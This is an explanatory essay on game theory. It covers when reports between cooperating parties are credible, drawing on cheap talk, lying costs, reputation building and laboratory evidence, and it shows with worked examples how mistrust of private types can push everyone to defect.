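# Incentives for honest reporting between cooperating parties, and how mistrust of reports prevents the best joint outcome

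## The problem in one worked example

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its long-standing questions is why parties who would all gain by working together so often fail to. Part of the reason is that each party knows things the other cannot see directly, such as what it wants, what a joint project would cost it, and what it did last month. The other has to rely on its *reports*, or statements about these hidden matters. Some are *misreports*, which differ from what the reporting party knows. A listener who sees that the speaker gains by being believed will *discount* the claim, or believe less than it literally says. Discounting is sensible, but it also hurts honest speakers, and everyone may end up choosing the safe, uncooperative course even though they would all prefer to cooperate. The parties can be two firms, two governments,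 a regulator and a company, or a person and an AI system that describes its own work.

In international relations, this pattern is called the security dilemma. Two governments that do not want to attack each other still compete for power because neither can rule out that the other wants to attack. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked when such governments can reassure each other. In his model, each government is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type, and trust is the probability one government assigns to the other being benign. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, used this model in a laboratory experiment, and Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, use a closely related one. A small example with the same structure shows how the problem arises.

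### Two parties and two types

Two parties choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. To *cooperate* is to choose the action that serves the joint outcome, and to *defect* is to protect or enrich oneself at its expense. Each party has a *type*, which is what it privately knows about itself, in this case its preferences. A *conditional cooperator* prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. An *opportunist* prefers to defect whatever the other does. Their payoffs are:

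| Own type and choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, cooperates | 4 | −6 |
| Conditional cooperator, defects | 3 | 0 |
| Opportunist, cooperates | 4 | −6 |
| Opportunist, defects | 5 | 0 |

Both parties know this table and know that a party is a conditional cooperator with probability 0.8, but neither knows the other's type. Mutual cooperation is the *best joint outcome*, the feasible outcome with the largest total gain. The pair's total gain from it is 8, whatever their types.

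An opportunist defects whatever the other party does, since 5 beats 4 and 0 beats −6. A conditional cooperator's choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to the other party cooperating. Cooperating yields 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6, on average, and defecting yields 3p. Cooperating is at least as good when 10p − 6 ≥ 3p, which means p ≥ 6/7, or about 0.857.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov give a general formula for this cutoff. When payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, the cutoff is ℓ/(1 + ℓ − g), where ℓ is the loss from cooperating alone and g is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. Dividing the example's payoffs by 4 gives ℓ = 1.5 and g = 0.75, so the cutoff is again 6/7. The cutoff rises with the lone cooperator's loss; if that loss were 4 instead of 6 in the original units, the cutoff would be 0.8, just low enough for these two parties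 to cooperate.

With a loss of 6, conditional cooperators cannot sustain cooperation. Opportunists never cooperate, so the chance p of meeting a cooperator is at most 0.8, which it reaches if every conditional cooperator cooperates. At p = 0.8, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.0 and defecting has one of 2.4. A conditional cooperator therefore does better by defecting even in the most favourable case, and once the others work this out, p falls to zero. In the only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies and beliefs in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone, everyone defects and gets 0.

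If the conditional cooperators could all keep cooperating, they would average 2.0 each and the opportunists would average 4.0, so mistrust leaves both groups worse off. In 64% of meetings (0.8 × 0.8), both parties are conditional cooperators whose interests don't conflict, yet each gets 0 when they could have had 4. In this example, it takes a fairly large share of opportunists to cause this loss. A much smaller share can be enough when each party also worries about what the other believes, because suspicion then spreads.

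### Why a promise changes nothing

The obvious remedy is to talk. Before they choose, one party could say, "I will cooperate if you do." This message is *cheap talk* because it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked.

Both a conditional cooperator and an opportunist would send this message. The conditional cooperator gains if the other party cooperates, and the opportunist gets 5 from a cooperating partner and 0 from a defecting one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, weights each type by how likely it was to send the message. Since both types are certain to send it, the listener's revised belief that the sender is a conditional cooperator is (0.8 × 1)/(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8. The message leaves the listener's belief unchanged and still short of 6/7.

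Gyarmathy and Lukyanov prove that, in their model, free messages from one side to the other carry no information in any equilibrium, so better wording would not help. If some message did make the listener more willing to cooperate, every type of sender would send it, and the listener could no longer use it to tell the types apart. The result is a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the listener ignores the uninformative reports. They add that a reply from the listener could make some informative talk possible. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, similarly find that in many situations, talking before acting does not enable countries to cooperate.

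Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, offer two tests that show why a plain promise to cooperate fails. A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has reason to carry it out. The promise fails the first test because opportunists also want it to be believed. At a trust of 0.8 it fails the second as well, even for honest parties. A conditional cooperator who knew that the other side believed its promise would still face a one-in-five chance that the other side was an opportunist, so it would do better by defecting.

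### What a check adds

Suppose now that someone checks each party's claim to be a conditional cooperator, and that the check exposes a false claim with probability v. With probability 1 − v it passes one, an error called a *miss*. Assume for the moment that it never flags a true claim; such *false alarms* complicate matters, as does the question of how often to check. Opportunists go on making the claim, since staying silent would give them away at once. After a clean result, the belief that the other party is a conditional cooperator is

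0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − v)).

| Chance of exposure, v | Belief after a clean result | Cooperating pays | Defecting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1/3 | 0.857 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 1/2 | 0.889 | 2.89 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The two payoff columns assume that conditional cooperators cooperate with anyone who passes the check. At v = 1/3, the belief reaches 6/7 and cooperation becomes possible. This weak check, which misses two out of three opportunists, is enough only because trust was already close to the cutoff. If half the parties were opportunists, v would have to be 5/6.

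Even a weak check helps a good deal. If conditional cooperators cooperate after clean results and defect otherwise, they average 2.4 over all meetings at v = 1/3, up from 0 without the check. Opportunists average about 2.7 because they still fool some partners, so even they should prefer a lenient check to none.

The check makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The cutoff of 6/7 applies to the belief that the other party *will cooperate*, while the check only provides evidence about whether it is the type that would like to. Even if perfect checks make two conditional cooperators certain of each other's type, both can still defect. If each expects the other to defect, cooperating yields −6 and defecting yields 0, so neither gains by switching alone. Yoder and Haynes note that universal defection is also an equilibrium of Kydd's game under all conditions. Like Kydd, they set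 it aside because they think parties with enough trust are unlikely to settle on the worse outcome when a better one is available.

Laboratory evidence suggests that this is optimistic when the parties cannot communicate. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play games in which everyone had a conditional cooperator's preferences and everyone knew it. In one of his three versions, the cutoff calculated from the printed payoffs is exactly 6/7, although his footnote gives 5/6. In that version, 13% of pairs reached the good outcome without messages, compared with 88% when one player could first send a slip reading "I intend to play" followed by a choice.

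The promise that was useless in the worked example helped a great deal here, with the same cutoff. The difference is the opportunists. Where they are common enough to keep trust below the cutoff, no promise can help. Once something other than a promise has dealt with them, the parties still need to settle which of two equilibria they are in, and talk seems to work well for that. Charness's games do not show how well it works when a few opportunists remain, as they do after an imperfect check.

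### Temptation, fear and haggling

The example contains two classic games, one for each type, and they fail for different reasons.

Two opportunists facing each other are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners in a joint enterprise choose high or low effort. Both get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, but a slacker with a hard-working partner gets 8 and leaves the partner 5. Each partner does better by slacking, whatever the other does. Neither talk nor knowledge removes this temptation, because even a partner who fully believed a promise of high effort would have no reason to match it. In a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran for comparison, senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept the promise in only 12% of those cases, and only two of 90 pairs ended in mutual cooperation. Farrell and Rabin do point to studies in which people facing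 moderate stakes play the prisoner's dilemma as if they wanted to return cooperation for cooperation. Such people are conditional cooperators, whatever their monetary payoffs, because a party's type depends on what it actually prefers.

Two conditional cooperators are in a *stag hunt*, named for hunters who can take a stag together or catch rabbits alone. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. Neither player gains by betraying a cooperating partner, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other will. That fear can come from doubt about the other's type or about what the other expects. Yoder and Haynes measured how persistent it is. Their 321 subjects played two rounds in randomly matched pairs, the first usually for smaller stakes, so that cooperating early could signal good intentions. When each player had one chance in three of being benign and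 first-round stakes were middling, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time. For part of that range of stakes, Kydd's model predicts that all such pairs cooperate. The subjects were nearly all undergraduates playing for about a dollar a round, so the exact rates may not hold in other settings, but these subjects showed much more mistrust than the model predicts.

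The example involves no haggling because there is only one way to cooperate and it pays both sides equally. Suppose there were two ways, one paying 4.5 to the first party and 3.5 to the second, the other the reverse. Both parties would want an agreement, but each would prefer the one that pays it more. Game theorists call this the *battle of the sexes*, after a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight. "I'm going to the opera" and "I'm going to the fight" each pass both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, but the couple still has a problem if one says the first while the other says the second. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) analysed firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and found that talk helps them coordinate, but never completely if there is even a small conflict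 over who gets what. Farrell and Rabin cite a result that, if the parties can talk long enough, each side in any plausible equilibrium expects at least what it would get under the other's favourite arrangement, because it can always give in.

These problems need different remedies. To remove temptation, someone has to change the payoffs. Information about the other side overcomes fear, and sometimes a promise is enough. Haggling requires a rule about who gets what, but such a rule usually depends on what each party says it needs, which creates new reasons to misreport.

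### Intentions, stakes and past conduct

What a report is *about* also affects how far anyone can trust or test it.

A report of intentions, such as "I will cooperate", is about the future, so an inspector has no fact to check yet. The check in the example instead tested the party's type, from which a listener could infer what it would probably do. A report of stakes describes what a party stands to gain or lose. This is a fact, but often only the party itself knows it or has a record of it, and bargaining gives the party a motive to misstate it. For example, a party that would lose 6 can claim that it would lose 8 and ask for a larger share as compensation.

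Reports of past conduct are the easiest to check, because the actions have already been taken and may have left traces, but without a check they can be harder to believe than a promise. Schlag and Vida (2015) treat talk about future plans and talk about past actions as separate problems, and Charness has data that give a reason to separate them. In one treatment he kept the payoffs with the 6/7 cutoff but made senders write down their choice before their message, so the message described a decision already made. Most of the benefit of talking disappeared, and results were not dramatically different from those without messages. A sender who has yet to choose can still be influenced by its own promise if it thinks the other side believes it, but a sender who has already chosen to defect only has a reason to hide that choice.

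Partners may also observe past conduct directly but misread it. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, each newcomer observes what the other side did, with some chance of error, and carries that single impression into the next encounter. A newcomer that mistook cooperation for an attack then has the strongest reason to strike first, even though the other group had done it no harm.

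## How much an unchecked claim can convey

The promise in the worked example conveyed nothing because both types wanted the listener to believe it. The interests of speakers and listeners are often less opposed. A regional manager who asks head office for money usually wants somewhat more than head office would grant if it knew what the manager knows, but not an unlimited amount. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a speaker can convey only rough information by talk alone, and that it gets rougher as the two sides' interests move apart.

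### A biased sender and a wary receiver

A sender knows a number t, the *state*, such as how promising the region is. The receiver knows only that t is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The sender sends a message, which is cheap talk, and the receiver then picks an action a, such as the size of the investment. In the simplest version of the model, the receiver's payoff is −(a − t)², so it wants the action to match the state. The sender's payoff is −(a − t − b)², so it wants the action to be higher than the state by b. Both sides know b, the sender's *bias*.

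The sender and receiver cannot sustain exact reports here. If the receiver took claims literally, a sender who knew t would claim t + b and get what it wanted. A receiver who expected this would subtract b, the sender would then add 2b, and so on without end.

Coarse reports can still be credible. For any two actions that the receiver sometimes chooses in an equilibrium, senders with low states prefer the lower action, senders with high states prefer the higher one, and the sender is indifferent at some state t* in between. The receiver takes the lower action only when the state is at or below t*, so that action cannot be above t*. The indifferent sender's favourite action, t* + b, lies halfway between the two actions, so it is at least b above the lower one, and the higher one is at least b above it. Any two actions must therefore differ by at least 2b, and only a limited number of them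 fit between 0 and 1. Wolitzky (2024) proves the same result for a wider class of payoffs in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of a few intervals contains the state.

The positions of the cuts follow from the same indifference. A receiver who learns only that t lies in some interval does best by choosing its midpoint. Suppose a cut at c separates an interval of width w from the next one up, of width w′. The two midpoints are c − w/2 and c + w′/2, and the point halfway between them is c + (w′ − w)/4. A sender at the cut is indifferent if that point is c + b, so w′ = w + 4b, and each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. With N intervals, the first of width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Because w is positive, an equilibrium with N messages exists only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

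For b = 1/20, the condition is N(N − 1) < 10, which allows at most three messages. With three messages, the intervals have widths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, so the cuts are at 2/15 and 7/15.

| Messages in use (b = 1/20) | Cuts | Receiver's actions | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (babbling) | none | 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Two | 2/5 | 1/5, 7/10 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
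| Three | 2/15, 7/15 | 1/15, 3/10, 11/15 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Exact truth, if the receiver could rely on it | every state | t | 0 | 0.0025 |

The intervals widen in the direction of the bias, so "low" is a fairly precise report and "high" is a vague one. In practice too, head office can more or less believe a manager who admits that prospects are poor, because the admission goes against the manager's own interest.

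The last two columns show that both sides lose. The sender's average loss is always the receiver's plus b², so both rank the equilibria in the same order and prefer finer reports. The sender would do best in the bottom row, where it always tells the exact truth and the receiver knows it. Unchecked claims can't produce that outcome, because if the receiver relied on exact claims, each sender would have reason to distort its own slightly. The bias directly adds 0.0025 to the sender's loss, and the mistrust it creates adds roughly another 0.016.

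At b = 1/4, even two messages become impossible, since 2b × 2 × 1 is then 1, and only babbling is left. Even a tiny bias greatly limits how much can be conveyed, and a bias of one thousandth of the range allows at most 22 distinct messages.

Babbling is always an equilibrium, even where more informative ones exist, and so are the cases in between. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a later argument for this by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which asks whether a sender with the lowest possible state would gain by proving it, if it could. With b = 1/20, this sender wants an action of 0.05. In the two-message equilibrium it gets 0.2 and would prefer 0, so it would gain by revealing its state. Its claim ought to be credible, since nobody expects an upward-biased sender to understate. In the three-message equilibrium it gets about 0.067,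 which it prefers to 0. Only the three-message equilibrium passes this test. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem holds, and they supplied a correct proof.

### Ways around the limit

The result depends on the sender being able to distort a report slightly. Wolitzky gives a version in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. A sender with a bias of 3/16 would still misreport, because at state 0 it wants 3/16, which is closer to 1/4 than to 0. With a bias below 1/8, the true state is closer to what the sender wants than the next state up, so exact reporting is an equilibrium. A speaker who would distort an answer on a continuous scale may therefore answer honestly when the possible answers are few and widely spaced.

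An unchecked claim can also convey which of two options is better when it can't convey how good either one is. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky works through, a seller has two goods, each with a value to the buyer that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer will take at most one, and has an outside option drawn from the same range. The seller only wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from general praise of the goods. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Both sides gain if it names the better one, because the buyer then expects a value of 2/3 from that good instead of 1/2, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. However, the seller is exactly indifferent between its messages, as Wolitzky points out for this whole class of models. If it earned slightly more on one of the goods, that difference could determine which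 one it names.

The receiver can instead let the sender decide. The sender would then choose t + b, and the receiver would lose b² every time. When b = 1/20, this loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.016 in the best equilibrium with talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites Dessein's finding that in this version of the model the receiver does better to delegate whenever talk could have conveyed anything. A receiver that keeps control can lose more from the sender's vagueness than it would have lost from a small bias. But the receiver must know that the bias is small, and a government in the security dilemma does not know this.

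### Why honest words get misread

Words in Crawford and Sobel's model have no fixed meaning. The sender could say "purple" instead of "middling" and nothing would change as long as both sides understood it. The model therefore explains why reports are vague, but not why people exaggerate or why listeners discount their claims. Kartik's model gives reports a literal meaning. The sender claims a particular value m and loses k(m − t)², which grows with the gap between the claim and the true value t. This loss could come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

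Senders then inflate. In equilibrium, over most of the range, each one claims about b/k more than the truth, and the receiver subtracts the same amount. Take b = 1/20 as before and k = 1/2, so that inflation is about 0.1:

- A sender whose state is 0.5 claims 0.6. The receiver expects inflation, works back to 0.5 and acts on it. The sender loses 0.0025 because the action is below what it wanted, and another 0.005 as the cost of the misreport, 0.0075 in all.
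- Suppose the same sender claims 0.5, which is true. The receiver subtracts 0.1 as usual and chooses 0.4. That is 0.15 below what the sender wanted, and it loses 0.0225.

This sender loses three times as much by telling the truth as by exaggerating. The exaggeration deceives nobody, but the sender still exaggerates because an honest report would make it look worse than it is. If only the receiver stopped discounting, it would overinvest, and if only the sender stopped exaggerating, it would be in the position of the second case. If both stopped together, the sender would avoid the 0.005 loss and the receiver would lose nothing, but each sender would then gain by exaggerating a little again.

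Senders also cannot inflate their claims beyond 1, so those near the top cannot separate themselves from those just below. In this example, all senders with states above roughly 0.88 claim exactly 1, and the receiver answers with about 0.94, while senders with lower states can still make theirs known. Kartik proves that some bunching at the top remains however high the cost of lying, although it shrinks as k rises.

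The receiver's average loss still falls from 0.016 under cheap talk to about 0.00015, because the receiver can undo the inflation nearly everywhere. A cost of lying also makes talk informative at biases where cheap talk would convey nothing, up to b = k + 1/4 in this version. And it can reverse the case for delegating the decision. The receiver does better to listen if k is at least 1/4 and the bias is below 3/16.

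Kartik's example is stock analysts whose employers have an underwriting relationship with the company they rate. These analysts tend to publish inflated recommendations, and k is higher the more their pay depends on accuracy. Kartik also shows that a sender who thinks some listeners are credulous will behave in much the same way, because the literal words then affect what those listeners do. A few credulous listeners can be enough to keep everyone exaggerating, and an honest newcomer who doesn't know how much others exaggerate will be at a disadvantage.

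### Promises that a defector would also make

A claim about intentions differs from a claim about a state because the speaker can still make it true or false. Robert Aumann's argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) concerns a stag hunt in which both players are conditional cooperators and both know it. A player's payoffs are:

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
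| Cooperate | 9 | 0 |
| Defect | 8 | 7 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and the best joint outcome, but it is risky. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the probability p that the other party cooperates satisfies 9p ≥ 8p + 7(1 − p), or p ≥ 7/8.

Suppose the players agree beforehand to cooperate. A player who means to keep the agreement wants the other to cooperate, because they then get 9 instead of 0, and so does a player who means to break it, because they then get 8 instead of 7. Both would agree, so Aumann concludes that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". A player who doubted the other before has the same reason to doubt afterwards. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. The same is true of the conditional cooperators in the worked example, because one that defects still wants its partner to cooperate,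 which gets it 3 instead of 0.

The promise does not pass both tests because a player who defects gets 8 if the other cooperates. If that payoff were 6, a player who planned to defect would prefer the other to defect too, and would have no reason to promise to cooperate. The promise would then pass both tests, although the payoff from mutual cooperation would be unchanged.

Farrell replied in 1988 that the order of talking and choosing matters. Aumann assumes that the speaker has already decided to defect and then looks for something useful to say. But a speaker who has not yet decided, and who expects the listener to believe its promise, does better by keeping it, because it gets 9 instead of 8. The listener can work this out, so it has a reason to believe the promise. Farrell and Rabin grant that Aumann has a point but suspect that talk would still lead the players to cooperate.

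This reasoning is circular, though harmlessly so. The promise is worth keeping if the listener believes it, and worth believing if the speaker expects to be believed. Nothing in the payoffs makes the players form these beliefs, and babbling, where messages convey no information, remains an equilibrium. Charness designed his experiment to test the disagreement between Aumann and Farrell, and the gap he found between messages written before the choice and after it suggests that real players do form them. Aumann's pessimism fits a speaker who has already decided, while Farrell's optimism fits one who hasn't. A listener outside the laboratory usually can't tell which kind of speaker it is facing, so there is reason to ask for commitments early, before the other side has settled on a plan.

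*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment that compared talk with observing what the other player did in the previous round, using a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and the game of chicken. Talk was more effective than observation when the payoffs gave players reason to keep their word, and less effective when they did not. This is roughly what Farrell and Rabin's tests predict.

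Communication sometimes increases cooperation even where theory predicts no effect. Balliet's meta-analysis *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), which pools experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and its many-player relatives, finds that communication increases cooperation by a large amount on average, and that face-to-face discussion has a much bigger effect than written messages. Charness's senders, who almost never reached mutual cooperation in his prisoner's dilemma, could only hand over a slip of paper with a fixed sentence. The contrast suggests that open conversation has an effect beyond that of a bare promise. It may let people judge each other's type, or it may change what they want by giving them an obligation to someone they have met. The pooled average can't be used to distinguish these explanations, and neither effect would help much between parties who communicate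 by formal statements.

### Small truths before a large lie

When the sender reports more than once, the receiver can compare its earlier reports with what turned out to be true. In Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. The friend tells the truth, and the enemy may also do so at first, so that the receiver will believe it when it later lies.

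In a two-round example, the receiver guesses each round which of two equally likely things is true, and the sender knows the answer. The receiver wins the stake with a right guess and loses it with a wrong one. A sender who is a friend gets the same payoff as the receiver, and a sender who is an enemy gets the opposite. The stake is 1 in the first round and 4 in the second, and the receiver initially believes there is a 40% chance that the sender is a friend. If the second round were the only one, the receiver would learn nothing from the sender's report. Following the report would mean following a probable enemy, and an enemy who expected the receiver to do the opposite would switch to the truth.

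When the small matter comes first, there is an equilibrium in which the enemy tells the truth about it two times out of three. The first report is then right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, so the receiver does well to follow it. If the report turns out to be true, the chance that the sender is a friend rises to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. That is just enough to make the receiver willing to follow the second report, on the large matter, and it does so three times out of four. An enemy that told the truth in the first round lies in the second. It loses 1 in the first round and gains 2 on average in the second, for a net gain of 1. If it had lied in the first round, it would have gained 1 and then had no influence. Since both choices give the same total, the enemy is willing to choose between them at random.

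The receiver's gain comes entirely from the small matter. On the large one, the receiver breaks even on average because the enemy always lies by then. If the starting trust rises to 60%, the enemy does better by always telling the truth in the first round. Friend and enemy then behave identically in that round, so the receiver learns nothing about the sender from a truthful first report. It still believes the sender is a friend with probability 0.6, follows the second report, and loses 4 when the sender is an enemy, which happens 40% of the time.

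A record of honesty is thus weaker evidence the more a party stands to gain from having one. It is strongest when the party could have gained by lying at the time, and weak when it could foresee a much larger gain later. This changes when the dealings have no known last round, a case discussed later with other ways to compare reports.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011), Özer, Zheng and Chen tested unchecked reports in a supply chain. A manufacturer has a private forecast of demand and sends a report to its supplier, who must build capacity before demand is known. The supplier pays for the capacity, and the manufacturer loses sales if there is too little, so the manufacturer would like more capacity whatever its forecast says. It has reason to send the highest report every time, and the supplier has reason to ignore it. The standard prediction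 is therefore babbling, where reports convey no information. Subjects playing the manufacturer did inflate their forecasts, but their reports still rose and fell with what they knew. Subjects playing the supplier relied on those reports to some extent, even though the manufacturers had no reputation to protect and no contract enforced that trust.

Groups that pay for something jointly have the same difficulty. In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, each member has private information about what a joint project is worth, and all would gain if everyone shared it truthfully. But if members believed each other's messages, each would always benefit from sending good news, because it would raise the others' contributions without risking the sender's own money. In equilibrium, communication therefore cannot improve contributions.

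Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, note that senders in such experiments consistently reveal more than equilibrium theory predicts, and they set out to learn why. They ran their sessions at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with 240 students. In the first task, a sender saw whether a colour was blue or green, each equally likely, and sent one of three messages: "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver then chose X, Y or Z. The payoffs depended on that choice and on the true colour:

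| Receiver's choice | Sender gets if blue | Receiver gets if blue | Sender gets if green | Receiver gets if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The receiver wants to choose X for blue and Y for green. If the receiver believed the reports, a sender who saw green would get 10 by telling the truth and 30 by saying "Blue", so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver ignores the message, chooses Z and gets 50.

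Receivers averaged 57.56 in the main treatment. Full information would have given them 80, so talk produced about a quarter of the gain it could have. Senders who saw blue said so 93% of the time. Those who saw green almost never reported it, and instead 53% said "Either" and 43% said "Blue".

Of the senders who chose "Either", 92% had seen green. A receiver who understood this would have answered Y and earned about 74 on average. Instead, 49% of the responses to "Either" were Z, the right answer if the message was true. Receivers trusted the messages too much, or distrusted the wrong one. They had better reason to trust "Blue", which was true three times out of four. Answering X to that message earned about 62 on average, and 62% of the responses to it were X.

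A second task tested statements about intentions. The sender announced which of two actions it would take in a game where it wanted both players to make the same choice and the receiver wanted them to differ. The extra honesty seen in the first task did not appear. Senders announced the first action 64% of the time when they went on to take it and 62% of the time when they took the other. Receivers earned 30.63 against a predicted 30, a difference small enough to be chance. This doesn't contradict Charness's result, because the players in his stag hunt wanted the same outcome, while the interests in this game are entirely opposed. It does show that people who give away information about facts don't necessarily give away their plans.

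### Aversion to lying or limited reasoning

Real senders may reveal more than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts because people dislike lying. In an experiment by Gneezy (2005), cited by Lafky and colleagues, subjects passed up a profitable choice when it required a lie but were willing to make it when the same payoffs involved no lie. Vanberg (2008) found that people also seem to value keeping their word for its own sake. If so, the cost k in Kartik's model is above zero even without audits, and senders in his model would reveal more than those in Crawford and Sobel's.

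The other explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. A naive sender tells the truth, and a naive receiver believes it. A slightly more sophisticated sender exploits that belief, a more sophisticated receiver allows for this, and so on. Equilibrium is the result of carrying this reasoning through completely. People who stop early, and who expect others to stop even earlier, keep some of the naive sender's honesty and the naive receiver's trust. Cai and Wang (2006) were the first to explain laboratory results this way.

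A sender's motive cannot be determined from the message alone. A sender who saw green and said "Either" may have been avoiding a lie, but a selfish sender who expected the receiver to take "Either" literally and choose Z would have sent the same message, since 50 is the most a sender can get when the colour is green. To tell these motives apart, Lafky and colleagues had 160 of their subjects play in teams of two. Before deciding, each member told their teammate what they expected the opposing team to do, what their own team should do, and why. The computer then carried out one member's choice at random, so both had a reason to argue for what they really thought best.

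Few senders expected the other side to behave as equilibrium requires, but in the colour task the vast majority made the selfishly best choice given what they did expect. Most of the truthful messages were therefore also the ones the sender expected to be most profitable. In a third task, subjects reported the lower of two dice rolls for a payment that rose with the number reported, with no other player to mislead or harm. Subjects' honesty in this task did little to predict their honesty with an opponent. Concern for the other side did not seem to matter either, since subjects knew in which rounds their opponents' earnings would count and behaved much the same in the other rounds. These findings held among the 80 subjects who played alone.

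This is fairly strong evidence for limited reasoning, at least for students playing an unfamiliar game a couple of times. It is weaker evidence that aversion to lying doesn't exist, because the dice task came last and was played once, and someone who dislikes lying can avoid it in the colour task by answering "Either", at no cost. Sutter (2009) complicates both accounts. In Gneezy's game, a significant share of senders told the literal truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it. Counting true statements would classify these senders as honest, although they meant to deceive.

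The two explanations predict different behaviour from parties with more at stake. If people reveal too much because they underestimate how far others discount what they say, the excess should disappear with experience, and professional negotiators or government ministries should behave more as the theory predicts than students do. If people reveal too much because lying bothers them, the excess should last as long as the speakers themselves would feel that discomfort, but it may not appear when an organisation drafts its statements by committee.

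## How a small chance of a bad partner leads everyone to defect

The conditional cooperators in the worked example gave up on cooperation because one party in five was an opportunist. They could have cooperated if the share had been one in seven or less. The example had only two types, but real parties differ by degrees. Some would strike first at the slightest alarm, and others only if they were almost certain of an attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, analyse a game with a range of types, in which a very small chance of meeting an opportunist can make everyone defect.

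### The conflict game

Two leaders simultaneously decide whether to attack (defect) or hold back (cooperate). An attack can also represent milder acts, such as buying new weapons or sending troops into disputed territory. Each leader has a cost of aggression, c, which only that leader knows. This cost can include moral reluctance as well as money, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. A leader who attacks a peaceful opponent gains m. A leader who holds back while the other attacks loses d, which is larger than m.

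| Own choice | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −d |
| Attack | m − c | −c |

A leader whose cost is below m is an opportunist, and one whose cost is between m and d is a conditional cooperator. A leader whose cost is above d holds back no matter what the other leader does. The worked example did not include this type.

Let p be the chance that the other leader attacks. Holding back then yields −pd on average, and attacking yields (1 − p)m − c, so attacking is better when c < m + p(d − m). As p rises, leaders with higher costs also prefer to attack.

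### How the fear spreads

Suppose that C = 1, m = 0.1 and d = 0.8, so that 10% of leaders are opportunists. A leader with a cost of 0.15 is not an opportunist and would hold back if the other side were certain to hold back too. But the other side attacks with a probability p of at least 0.1. At p = 0.1, every leader with a cost below 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.17 does better to attack, so this leader attacks out of fear.

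Other leaders can work this out too. They now face a 17% chance of attack, which raises the cutoff to 0.219. That raises it again to 0.253, then to 0.277, and so on. Each newly frightened group is 0.7 times the size of the one before, so the additions shrink and the total settles at one third. The end point can be calculated directly. If leaders with costs below x attack, then p = x/C, and a leader exactly at the cutoff is indifferent when x = m + (x/C)(d − m). This gives

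x = mC / (C − (d − m)).

| Loss from being attacked, d | Opportunists | Leaders who attack | Pairs at peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 17% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 33% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 67% | 11% |
| 1 or more | 10% | 100% | 0% |

The rows differ only in the loss from being attacked. Once d reaches C, no leader is peaceful enough to hold back regardless of what the other side does, and fear affects every leader.

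The loss can also be political. Baliga and Sjöström describe a version, developed with Lucca, in which some leaders lose office if they hold back while the other side attacks. If office is worth 0.2 to both leaders, a loss d of 0.8 effectively becomes 1, and everyone attacks.

When d is above C, even a very small share of opportunists leads every leader to attack. Take C = 1, d = 1.2 and m = 0.01, so one leader in a hundred is an opportunist. Each frightened group is now 1.19 times as large as the one before. The share who attack rises from 1% to 2.2%, 3.6% and 5.3%, and reaches 100% by the eighteenth step. The average leader loses 0.5, although in 98% of pairs neither leader is an opportunist and both would rather have peace. Peace is an equilibrium only when m is exactly zero.

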